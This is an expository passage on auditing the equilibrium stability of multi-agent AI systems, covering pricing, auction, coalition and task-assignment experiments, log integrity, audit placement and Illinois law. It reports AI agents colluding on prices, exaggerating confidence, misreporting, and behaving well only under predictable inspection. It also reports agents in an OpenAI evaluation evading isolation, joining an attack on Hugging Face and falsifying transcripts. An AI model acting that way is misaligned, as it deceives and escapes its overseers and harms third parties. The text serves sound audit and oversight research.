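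Records also leave out how agents would react to events that never occurred, as the two versions of the five-and-five profile showed. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for programs that learn to imitate agents from recordings of equilibrium play. Its example is a three-state game in which the agents' interests are exactly opposed. Agent 2 first chooses between a safe state, where both agents get 0, and a contest that resembles pennies. In equilibrium, agent 2 always chooses the safe state, so the recordings don't show how agent 1 would play in the contest.

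Suppose that in the contest agent 1 wins 3 from agent 2 if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If agent 1 would toss a fair coin, agent 2 would lose 1 on average by entering, so its deviation gain is 0 and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If agent 1 would always show heads, agent 2 could enter, show tails and win 1, so its deviation gain is 1. The records are identical in both cases. An imitator that learned only from them would have to guess how to play in the contest, and agent 2 could exploit a wrong guess. Freihaut and colleagues show that more recordings of the same kind do not help.

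If agents occasionally reach the contest by accident, the records contain some information about it. The rarer these visits are compared with how often a deviating agent could cause them, the more data the auditor needs. If a deviator could enter the contest in every round but it occurs in only one recorded round in 1,000, the auditor needs roughly 1,000 times as many rounds as if it occurred in every one.

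The random prices that the collusion audit requires are similarly useful because they produce occasional price cuts. If the auditor also has the rivals' later prices, it can see how they reacted. But a rival may ignore a one-round cut and still start a price war over a month-long one. If no seller has ever kept prices low for a month, the records do not show how rivals would respond.

An auditor who can ask the agents what they would do in situations that have not occurred is in a much better position. Freihaut and colleagues give a method for imitators that can visit any reachable state and ask what the original agents would do there. The number of questions the method needs grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, and does not depend on how rarely the states appear in ordinary play. In the three-state game, an auditor could place agent 1 in the contest repeatedly and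 count how often it shows heads.

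## Experiments with learning and language-model agents

An auditor who can run the agents can create events that are missing from the logs. In a market, for example, the auditor can make one seller cut its price, record how its rivals respond, and calculate whether the cut increased the seller's profit.

### Forcing a price cut

The journal article *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports a well-known version of this test. Two simulated sellers learned to set prices by Q-learning, the method used in the regret simulations described earlier. In each period, a seller saw both prices from the previous period and picked one of 15 prices, so its policy was a table with one price for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The sellers experimented less over time, and the researchers treated learning as finished once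 neither table had changed for 100,000 periods.

The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of two learning settings. The sellers could not communicate, but their average profit ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

A response like this can make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose a cut adds 3 to a seller's profit today, and the price war then lowers its profit by 4, 3, 2 and 1 over the next four periods. If profit loses 5% of its value with each period of delay, as in the experiment, the seller loses about 6 overall.

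A forced price cut tests only one deviation, but Calvano and colleagues had both sellers' complete tables, so they could calculate a seller's best response exactly. With the rival's table fixed, the seller's Markov decision process has only 225 states, so the calculation is quick even though the seller has more than 10²⁶⁴ possible tables. A policy with a longer memory could not do better than this best response, because the rival reacts only to the latest prices.

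At the most closely examined settings, both sellers were playing best responses in 50.5% of sessions. This share depended on whether prices had settled.

| Prices after learning | Share of sessions | Share of these in Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Repeating every two periods | 23.8% | 29.4% |
| Repeating over three or more periods | 11.9% | 2.5% |

The other sessions were mostly close to equilibrium. On average, the sellers gave up 0.2% of the payoff they could have had. Since these losses cannot be negative, an average of 0.2% means that at most a fifth of them can exceed 1%. An auditor who required an exact equilibrium would fail half the sessions, while one who accepted a deviation gain of up to 1% would pass most of them. The sellers were very rarely in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because they had learned little about situations that seldom arose.

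The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Sellers with no memory of past prices earned only a little more than the competitive profit. When sellers put much less weight on future profit, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the gap to 16%. These results support the view that the threat of a price war kept prices high in the main experiment.

The best-response calculation treats both tables as fixed. A deployed seller that keeps learning would change its table after a rival deviated, so an auditor would have to treat the learning rule as part of the seller's policy.

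### Sellers built on language models

Language-model agents have too many possible memories for an exact calculation of this kind. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), an October preprint, each seller is a language model that sees the last 30 periods and a note it wrote to itself. Instead of calculating a best response over the whole interaction, the experiment copies the market and compares what happens with and without a price cut:

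1. Two sellers interact for 100 periods, in 40 separate sessions. For one model, Qwen3-8B in its "thinking" mode, there are 20 sessions of 60 periods.
2. At three points in each session (two in thinking mode), the researchers copy the market and both sellers.
3. In the copy, one seller either charges the price that would earn it the most that period, given its rival's current price, or cuts its own price by 10%.
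4. The original and the copy then run for six more periods (four in thinking mode) with the same random seeds, so that differences between them come from the price cut and not from luck.

The experiment classifies the rival's reaction as punishment if it is statistically significant and the cut is unprofitable. If the rival reacts but the one-period best response is still profitable, the reaction counts as weak. An auditor should treat a weak reaction as evidence of instability, because the deviation is profitable over the periods measured. A finding of punishment is less conclusive because either of the two cuts can produce it, whereas stability requires both to be unprofitable. The test would also miss a smaller cut or a price war that starts in the seventh period.

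The same preprint tests how Q-learning sellers respond when a rival raises its price. Sellers whose objective includes future profit cut their prices after a rival's rise as well as after a rival's cut, so they are reacting to any departure from the usual prices and not specifically to undercutting. Sellers whose objective includes only current profit react to neither. Stability depends only on whether the deviating seller ends up worse off, though a competition authority might care whether the other seller was enforcing a high price or reacting to a surprise.

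Language models also produce written reasoning that researchers can read and edit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (preprint, September 2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language-model sellers charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. When the researchers inserted reasoning that expressed concern about a price war, prices rose significantly. The sellers also tended to lower their prices after a competitor did.

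Fear of a price war can keep prices steady even if a price cut would not start one. Suppose each of two sellers expects the other to retaliate, but neither would respond to a small cut. Each could gain by making one, so the configuration is not an equilibrium, even though neither seller changes its price. An auditor who read only the sellers' reasoning would find a convincing explanation for their high prices and could wrongly conclude that the prices were stable. Forcing one seller to make a small cut would show that the other does not retaliate.

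### An auction in which honesty is the best policy

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026 preprint) used an auction to test whether an agent will choose an action when the rules make it the best one whatever the other agents do. The auction's rules were designed to work with two common standards for AI agents. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find and message one another, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. Neither standard specifies how an agent should bid or negotiate.

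Three agents each submit a sealed bid for one item. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 90 to one agent and the others bid 65 and 40. If the agent bids 90, it wins, pays 65 and gains 25. Any other bid above 65 would bring the same gain, and a bid below 65 would lose the item. In this kind of auction, bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid, a property economists call strategy-proofness.

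Albayaydh and Zhao ran the auction 30 times with each of two Llama models.

| Model | Highest-value agent won | Winner bid exactly its value of 90 | Range of winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75–100 |

Both models faced the same rules, so incentives alone cannot explain the difference in their bidding. An auditor who inferred truthful bidding from the rules would have been wrong about one of the models. Checking only who won the item would not have revealed the error, because the right agent won every time.

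The untruthful bids do not show that the configuration was unstable. If the other agents bid 65 and 40, the winner gains 25 with any bid from 75 to 100, so its deviation gain is zero. The agent that values the item at 65 would have to pay at least 75 to win, so it cannot gain either. Honest bidding is a best response under these rules, but here many dishonest bids are equally good. To predict which of several best responses an agent will choose, the auditor has to observe the agent.

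The same bidding habits could become costly against closer competition. If the highest competing bid were 80, an agent that bid 75 would lose the item and miss a gain of 10. If it were 95, an agent that bid 100 would win and lose 5. These trials therefore do not show whether the smaller model would be in equilibrium in other auctions.

Measurement errors can also create a false failure or hide a real one. In an early run, the software read the first number in Llama 4 Scout's answer instead of its final bid, which made the model appear less truthful. The researchers corrected the mistake and repeated the experiment.

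In a separate task, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued a different good twice as much as the other, so an even split produced 75% of the highest possible total value. Across 30 trials per condition, agreements from free conversation averaged 75% of that maximum for one model and 76% for the other. Fixed message formats and software that checked each message raised these averages to 78% and 83%. The software checked whether an offer followed the rules but did not check whether the agent could have made a better one.

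### Do agents choose what pays them most?

In the October preprint *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether agents choose best responses. Six agents using three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) each proposed an answer to a search query and stated its confidence that the answer was relevant. A platform then selected the two most confident agents. The test covered 200 queries, giving 1,200 reports in each condition.

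When the agents benefited only from being selected, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced the average increase to 0.070. Some exaggeration remained because the penalty grows with the square of the error, so small exaggerations are penalized very little. If the accuracy reward has a weight of 1, exaggerating by 0.1 lowers an agent's expected reward by only 0.01. An agent just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating whenever selection is worth more than this loss.

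The researchers then gave the agents a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, without indicating which was best. They compared the accuracy reward with two payment rules designed to make honesty the best strategy. Compensated Proper Scoring cancels the benefit of selection and rewards accuracy. Audited Pivot Scoring also charges an agent for the value lost by the agents it displaces and credits it for an answer that a random audit finds relevant.

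| Payment rule | Agents that chose the report with the highest expected payoff | Average distance from the agent's original belief | Platform selected the same agents as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 78.3% | 0.325 | 0.0% |
| Compensated Proper Scoring | 93.7% | 0.007 | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 86.7% | 0.014 | 85.5% |

Even when they could see the payoffs, 6% to 22% of agents did not choose the best report. The small distances in the last two rows suggest that most of these mistakes were slight. But a small loss in payoff can allow a larger change in behaviour. With an accuracy weight of 1, an agent that gives up at most 0.01 in payoff could still misstate its belief by up to 0.1. An auditor who accepts ε = 0.01 should therefore check separately whether misreports of that size would change who gets selected.

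Agents may also fail to use a profitable deviation. In an April 2026 preprint, *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak paired a trader with a risk manager, both using GPT-4.1. The trader proposed deals and reported whether they were within risk limits. The risk manager audited 30% of the reports. They ran 200 episodes in each setting, repeated with five random seeds.

Let V be the trader's gain if the risk manager approves a deal that breaks the limits, L its penalty if an audit exposes the false report, and p the probability of exposure. Apart from the cost of writing the report, misreporting earns an average of

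(1 − p)V − pL

If every audit exposes a false report, p is 0.3.

| V | L | Average gain from misreporting | Approved deals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.0% |

By this formula, misreporting would benefit the trader in the first two settings, yet hardly any bad deals got through. In the main experiment, the rate stayed below 1% even when the risk manager audited nothing. Bańka and Chudziak attribute the stability to the audits and the risk manager's cautious approval rules. The approval rules may have contributed, because the formula assumes that every unaudited false report succeeds. But the threat of an audit cannot explain honesty when there are no audits, so the trader's prompt or training is a likelier cause. The researchers acknowledge that results may vary with the prompt and the model. Another trader with the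 same incentives might misreport.

### Groups that no agent says it wants to leave

The preprint *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied how agents divide themselves into groups to answer questions. The experiment used six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay in its group, join another or work alone, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

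The researchers call a division into groups Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another existing group or be alone. This is the usual equilibrium condition, where an agent's action is its choice of group. An agent can join a group without its members' permission. The number of comparisons needed to check the condition grows as n² for n agents, because each agent compares its own group with at most n alternatives. With six agents, this is about 30 questions. The researchers asked each question three times and took the majority answer. The check covers only moves by one agent at a time, while a test for strong equilibrium would also cover several agents moving together.

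Of six methods tested in 400 episodes each, a structured prompt produced the highest rate of stability. The prompt asked agents to compare skills, expected performance and coordination costs before choosing. With this prompt, 73.2% of episodes ended in a stable division, compared with 58.4% when agents reasoned step by step without the structure and 41.8% when they only stated a preference.

Guo and colleagues also prove that agents will reach a stable division if four conditions hold:

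- If two groups are worth different amounts to an agent, the difference is at least δ.
- Every move that benefits an agent also raises the total value of all the groups.
- A more skilled member is worth at least as much to a group as a less skilled one.
- An agent reliably recognises the better of two groups when they differ by more than ε, and ε is less than δ/2.

The argument resembles the one for the two servers, except that the potential function is the groups' total value, which rises with every improving move.

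The agents in the experiment did not meet the last condition. Guo and colleagues estimated ε at 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. They report a δ of 0.082, so ε would have to be below 0.041. They acknowledge this and offer a weaker result, which uses how consistently agents repeat their choices to estimate how often a division will be stable. For the structured prompt, it gives a lower bound of about 35%.

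Their published figures imply an even smaller δ. A group's value is the average, over three skills, of the best score any member has, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members share this value equally. By this formula, a GPT-4 agent gets 0.182 if it pairs with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 if it pairs with a Claude agent. The difference is 0.003, so δ cannot be 0.082.

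The formula also implies that every agent should work alone. Each agent gets at least 0.51 on its own but at most 0.19 in any group, because the coordination cost is so high. The only Nash-stable division under these payoffs is six agents working separately. The difference between an agent's payoff alone and in a group is more than 0.3, which is larger than any estimated value of ε, so the agents should have been able to recognise it.

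The agents formed 2.8 groups on average. At most 36% of episodes could therefore have ended with all six agents working alone, and only if every other episode ended with a single group. So roughly half or more of the divisions counted as stable must have contained agents that would have gained by leaving.

The stability check uses agents' stated preferences and does not calculate their payoffs. The 73.2% is the share of episodes in which no agent said it wanted to move. This may help predict whether the groups will last, but it does not show that no agent could gain by leaving, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time counts as stable.

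### Stability of task assignments

When a system assigns work to agents that all serve one operator, an auditor may want to know whether the operator could assign it better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues developed iCORE-Audit for this purpose in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (preprint, July 2026). The tool records each piece of work, who is responsible for it and what evidence supports it.

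Let v(m, q) be the value, between 0 and 1, of having agent m do a piece of work q. The operator decides in advance how to calculate this from evidence about the agents' abilities. If agent a currently has the work, the assignment is ε-stable when

max over m of [ v(m, q) − v(a, q) ] ≤ ε

where m ranges over the agents able to do the work. For example, if one agent's value for checking a piece of code is 0.80 and the best alternative's is 0.83, the assignment is stable at the ε of 0.05 used in the experiments.

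Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate fully and do not act strategically, so their definition of stability concerns an assignment's value to the operator, not an agent's incentive to change its behaviour. If an agent assigned to check code saved effort by approving it unread, the assignment would remain stable as long as no other agent would be much more valuable to the operator in that job.

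Assuming cooperation also means that if every piece of work is ε-stable, no reassignment of all the work together can improve the weighted average value by more than ε. This holds because the method compares values one piece at a time in the current situation. In the server game, by contrast, a server's value to one agent depends on where the others go. If one agent is best at every job, the method would recommend giving it every job unless the values or the list of available agents accounted for its workload.

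The experiments compared iCORE-Audit with a version that saw the same records but gave the agents no feedback. They included 540 controlled episodes and 108 with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, across all the systems tested. The quality score is the average of the share of work supported by evidence and the share of work with a stable assignment. Task performance is the weighted share of required work that the agents completed correctly.

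| Setting | Measure | Observation only | iCORE-Audit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Quality score | 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.115 |
| Controlled | Task performance | 0.638 | 0.789 | 0.151 |
| Language model | Quality score | 0.586 | 0.850 | 0.264 |
| Language model | Task performance | 0.356 | 0.667 | 0.310 |

The gains in task performance are the stronger evidence, because iCORE-Audit rejects any repair that would lower the work's quality score. The comparison with the language model used only 18 matched pairs of episodes, and the agents chose from a limited set of proposals instead of working freely.

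### Other prompts, models and group sizes

A laboratory result applies only to the configuration that the researchers tested. In the auction, Llama 4 Scout bid truthfully in all 30 trials. If further trials were independent and used the same setup, an auditor could be 95% confident that it would bid truthfully at least 90% of the time. The result doesn't show how it would bid under a different prompt, and the other Llama model's results show how much a change of model can matter. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that an operator who upgrades a model without repeating the tests could unknowingly change how agents respond to incentives.

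Pricing experiments show similar sensitivity. Fish and colleagues found that small differences in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026 preprint) finds that prices also depend on how the agents receive past data, what they can remember, whether they see rivals' prices and whom they compete against. An auditor therefore has to match the deployed system on all of these, as well as on the model and prompt.

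The rates in the coalition experiment measure whether agents say they want to move, but they still show how much a laboratory result can change when conditions vary. Except where marked in the table, they are for six agents with mixed models, the structured prompt and a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are.

| Condition | Episodes ending in a stable division |
|---|---|
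| Llama 3 only | 62.3% |
| GPT-4 only | 78.5% |
| Claude 3 only | 81.2% |
| 4 agents | 82.3% |
| 6 agents | 73.2% |
| 8 agents | 64.8% |
| 10 agents | 57.2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 62.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 41.5% |

Guo and colleagues suggest that the rate is roughly 1.9/√n for n agents when n is at least six. This would give 19% for 100 agents, but they tested no more than ten, and the formula fails at four agents, where it gives 95%. An auditor of a large system should not rely on such an extrapolation. Testing a few of the system's agents separately would not help either, because each agent would have fewer others to react to.

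If a deployment uses thousands of prompts, the auditor can test a random sample of them. If 59 sampled prompts all pass a reliable test, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the prompts in use would pass. This does not cover prompts the operator adds later, and a new model version requires a new sample.

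## Evidence from running deployments

A verdict of stability applies to the system the auditor examined, which may differ from the one that is running. The agents may communicate in ways nobody declared, the records may be wrong, the auditor may not have seen part of the system, or the system may have changed since the audit.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with many agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within about five days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Roughly 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

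An equilibrium check that treated the agents as separate would have analysed the wrong game. It would have assumed that each agent's payoff depended only on how it handled its own task, so that the auditor could examine one agent's options at a time. But the agents' policies also covered what to tell the others and how to use what they reported. METR found that some agents joined experiments because the results would help the group, even though joining risked failure on their own tasks. A model of one agent working alone cannot represent that choice.

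An auditor who wants to rely on isolation has to test it. A reasonable start is to list everything that one agent can change and another can observe, since any such resource could carry messages. Correlated choices in the logs are weaker evidence of communication, because copies of one model may make similar choices without any contact.

### Self-reported fixes

The three researchers who investigated the July case had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts for their third visit. Even so, a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Until the third visit, the researchers also mistook an agent's name in the messages for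 the name of a project phase.

Records can mislead an auditor without any tampering, for instance when an agent reports that it has fixed a fault and nobody checks. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) applied three mechanical tests to each of ten such reports from a live platform where 19 agents work on linked problems. A coordinating agent had announced each fix to all the others.

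| Test | Fixes that passed |
|---|---|
| The file's last change was no earlier than the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The file named in the announcement contained the protective code | 6 of 10 |
| The announcement gave enough detail for someone else to find and confirm the fix | 8 of 10 |

The test of the named file is the most informative. The timestamp test is nearly useless because an agent that finishes a fix, announces it and then leaves the file alone will fail, while any unrelated later edit counts as a pass.

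Lei and Lei's four failures show that the announcements were unreliable about where a fix was, but the study found no fix that was clearly missing. In two cases the code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a file of the right name in a different directory. In the fourth, the code was within the area they had searched, and they cannot say why it failed their check. These cases don't support their conclusion that some fixes may not exist at all.

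Ten cases are also very few, so the 95% confidence interval for the 60% pass rate is wide, from 26% to 88%. The researchers run the platform, operate the coordinating agent and did the checking themselves. They inspected the code but did not test whether it worked.

A mistake about where a change was made can still matter to an audit of stability. Suppose an operator reports removing the rule that grants a large discount for a secret code. If it edited a copy of the pricing program that no agent uses, then the profitable deviation is still available. The auditor has to inspect the program that the agents call, or submit the secret code and check whether the discount still applies.

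### Logs that someone could have altered

Software can make tampering easier to detect by chaining records together. Each record includes a hash of the record before it, which is a short fingerprint computed from that record's data. If someone changes an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, tested such a log in simulations where several agents act at once. They corrupted the log in 1,332 ways by deleting, duplicating, swapping, modifying or cutting off records. When the checker had its own copy of the final record, it rejected every corrupted log. Without that copy, it accepted all 144 logs that had been cut off at the end of a complete step. The internal checks also failed to detect all 12 attempts to alter information in a log and then recompute the fingerprints.

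The auditor should therefore receive the latest fingerprint at regular intervals and store it where the operator cannot change it. This protects a record only after it is written. Chen and colleagues stress that replaying a log can show that it is consistent but not that it is authentic, so an entry that was false from the start will pass the replay.

An operator can reduce false entries by taking record-keeping away from the agents. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a program that sits between each agent and its tools. Each time the agent uses a tool, the program records the time and fingerprints of the input and output, then signs the record with a key. In a test with 150 episodes, the signed records allowed perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of episodes, compared with 73% for ordinary log monitoring. The average time to detect a violation fell from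 21.8 seconds to 11.9.

These figures need confirmation because the paper's text reports a 12.4% improvement in detection time, while the times in its results table imply 45%. The method also covers only actions that pass through the recording program, so if an agent reaches its tools another way, those actions leave no signed record.

Few deployed systems are likely to keep records of this quality. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that if public agent code has visible gaps in basic security, it probably won't meet the more demanding requirements of auditing after deployment. This is plausible, but it infers the state of the records from security gaps rather than from the records themselves.

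### Parts that belong to someone else

When several organisations' agents work together, an auditor invited by one of them may have no right to inspect the others. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a measure of how much such an auditor can see. They treat the system as a network of services, which are the pieces of software that agents build and run, joined by bindings such as data flows or calls from one service to another. For a given person,

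inspectability = bindings that the person can see / all bindings

In one example, a project has 50 services with three dependencies each, which makes 150 bindings. An auditor who spends five minutes on each binding needs 12.5 hours. Four such projects running at once have 600 bindings and need 50 hours of auditing, although the projects themselves might finish in under two hours. More auditors could solve that problem, but if a partner organisation owns 25 of the 50 services and keeps them private, inspectability falls to about 0.5 and extra work will not raise it.

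The 0.5 figure depends on what the auditor can see at the boundary. It is right if each organisation sees exactly the bindings that start from its own services. If the services connect at random, inspectability is about 0.75 when the auditor misses only the bindings inside the partner's half, and about 0.25 when seeing a binding requires access to both ends. An auditor who reports the measure should say which rule applies.

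The share of bindings an auditor can see also overstates the share of agents whose stability the auditor can check, because calculating an agent's deviation gain requires knowing everything that affects its payoff. If each agent's payoff depends on three bindings and bindings are hidden at random, an inspectability of 0.9 leaves all three visible for about 73% of agents, and an inspectability of 0.5 does so for only one in eight. For the remaining agents, the auditor can use payoff limits, as with the unexplored branches of an equilibrium certificate.

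Ruan and Zhang would close the gap by recording all bindings on a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change. Anyone could then reconstruct the whole network, which would bring inspectability to 1. Each service would also register a fingerprint of its code. The ledger would not show how a service works inside, and it would list only registered bindings, so a system could score 1 and still contain agents with an undeclared channel. The paper reports no results from the AgentCity experiments, which were still in progress when it appeared.

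### Where to put a limited number of checks

An auditor usually can't check every part of a system, even when all of it is visible. In a system built on language models, each check may require a call to a model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, study where to use a fixed number of checks to keep an error or a malicious message from spreading between agents.

Their method draws a graph of the agents' outputs, with an arrow from each output to the later ones that use it. Every output u gets a weight:

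w(u) = (rounds since the last audit of its agent) × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on u)

An unchecked output adds its weight to its own exposure and to that of every later output it reaches without passing a check. The method places one check at a time where it most reduces total exposure, recalculating after each, until the budget runs out.

In a chain where output A feeds B, B feeds C and C feeds D, and each agent was last audited one round ago, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A check at B stops the weights of A and B, 7 in total, from reaching C and D, so it removes 14 units of exposure. Checks at A, C and D would remove 12, 9 and 0, so B is the output to check. If nobody had audited C's agent for ten rounds, C's weight would be 20 and a check there would remove 27, so C would be the output to check.

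At each check, a language model reviews all the work done since the last check. If it finds a problem, the system discards the affected work and redoes it.

In the experiments, 20% of the agents tried to make the task fail. On a set of coordination problems, this reduced the average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and BRA-Audit restored it to 0.82. A method in which agents inspect each other in every round reached 0.84, but BRA-Audit used 17.2% fewer tokens. Across all the tasks, BRA-Audit used between 17.2% and 40.6% fewer tokens than the two most thorough methods.

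The table shows how the result depends on the share of candidate outputs checked, for a set of reasoning questions and a research task. The false alarms come from separate runs in which no agent misbehaved.

| Outputs checked | Score, reasoning | Score, research | False alarms, reasoning | False alarms, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0% | 0% |
| 40%, placed at random | 0.820 | 0.821 | not stated | not stated |
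| 40%, placed by BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 0.902 | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 0.893 | 0.897 | 12.0% | 16.0% |

Good placement clearly helped, and checking every output used more resources without improving the research score. The experiments measure how well a task recovers from bad outputs, but like iCORE-Audit, the method doesn't measure what any agent could gain by changing its policy.

An auditor of stability could also use the placement rule to decide which agents to check for profitable deviations. These searches take a lot of resources, so it makes sense to start with agents that nobody has tested for a long time and that influence many others. The schedule should also include some random choices, because an agent that knows the rule and the graph could otherwise predict the checks and behave well only for them, like the cleaner in Hyland's example who cleans only before a predictable inspection.

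### When a verdict expires

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that the profile with six agents on server A and four on server B is stable. Several small changes would make that verdict wrong.

| Change | Effect on the profile | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff: the delay on B falls from 6 to 5 | Each agent on A gains 1 by moving | Measured delays, published fees and rules |
| Entrant: an eleventh agent joins A | The delay on A is 7, so an agent there gains 1 by moving | A register of agents and their operators |
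| Tool: the agents can now reach a third server with a delay of 4 | Every agent gains 2 by moving there | A list of each agent's tools and permissions |
| Model: after an update, the six agents on A would leave for good if a seventh ever joined | An agent on B could join, wait 7 for one day and 1 from then on | Version fingerprints and repeated tests |

The changed model is the hardest to notice because the logs stay the same until an agent on B tries server A. A fingerprint of the model would reveal that something had changed, and repeating the test with a seventh agent would show what had changed.

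A verdict can remain valid after the system changes. The profile with five agents on each server remains an equilibrium when the delay on B falls to 5, because everyone then waits 5 and nobody gains by moving. The auditor can work out in advance how much payoffs can change before the verdict needs rechecking. If every payoff changes by at most η, deviation gains rise by at most 2η, the same bound as for errors in simulated payoffs. For example, if the audit showed that no agent could gain more than 0.02 by deviating, and the tolerance is 0.05, the verdict remains valid as long as no payoff changes by more than 0.015.

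A similar bound covers small changes in behaviour. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agents play a single round, and one agent's new model changes its choice with a probability of at most 1%. Then each other agent's deviation gain rises by at most 0.02. If a provider updates the model behind all ten agents in this way, each gain could rise by as much as 0.19, which is more than most margins.

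The auditor can estimate how often the choice changes by running the old and new models in the same randomly selected situations with the same random seeds. If the models make the same choice in all 299 independent trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that the update affects at most 1% of choices. This result applies only to the kinds of situation the auditor sampled, and in a longer interaction a deviating agent may lead the others into different ones.

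No such bound applies when agents gain a new tool, since a new action may have a far higher payoff than any existing one. Removing an action that nobody uses doesn't affect stability in a single round, but in a repeated interaction it can invalidate a finding of stability, because the unused action may be the threat that deters other agents from deviating. For example, if a platform bans deep price cuts, sellers can no longer answer an undercutting rival with a price war.

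The code fingerprints in AgentCity would reveal a change to a registered service's code, but not an update to a model that the service calls on a provider's computers. To detect such an update, the operator would need the provider to announce model versions, or would have to repeat a fixed set of tests every day.

A register of accounts can fail to show a change in who controls the agents, which matters when the operators are the real players. Lei and Lei note that some parties on their platform run several accounts, so there are fewer independent operators than accounts. They also describe a deliberate test in which one of their agents withdrew 50 entries from the platform in under a second. Nobody noticed for at least six hours, and the withdrawal was discovered through another agent's public post, not the automated monitoring. An auditor who relies on alerts should test how long they take,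 because an agent can profit from a deviation until somebody responds.

### What the Illinois audit law covers

Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or Senate Bill 315, places its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028. The California and New York laws have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for later ones.

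The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own published safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects model weights, responds to serious incidents and manages the risk that a model used internally could circumvent oversight. Hunton's list does not include interaction between agents or the stability of a configuration of agents.

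To keep assessments current, the Act requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new review. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises a further duty to publish a report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Both duties concern the model, but a new fee, tool or competitor on a marketplace can invalidate a finding of stability even if no model changes.

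Most operators of such marketplaces would also fall outside the law, because its duties apply to a handful of very large developers, not ordinary business users (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). A covered developer could still choose to include tests of interacting agents in its framework, and the annual audit would then have to check whether it had run them.
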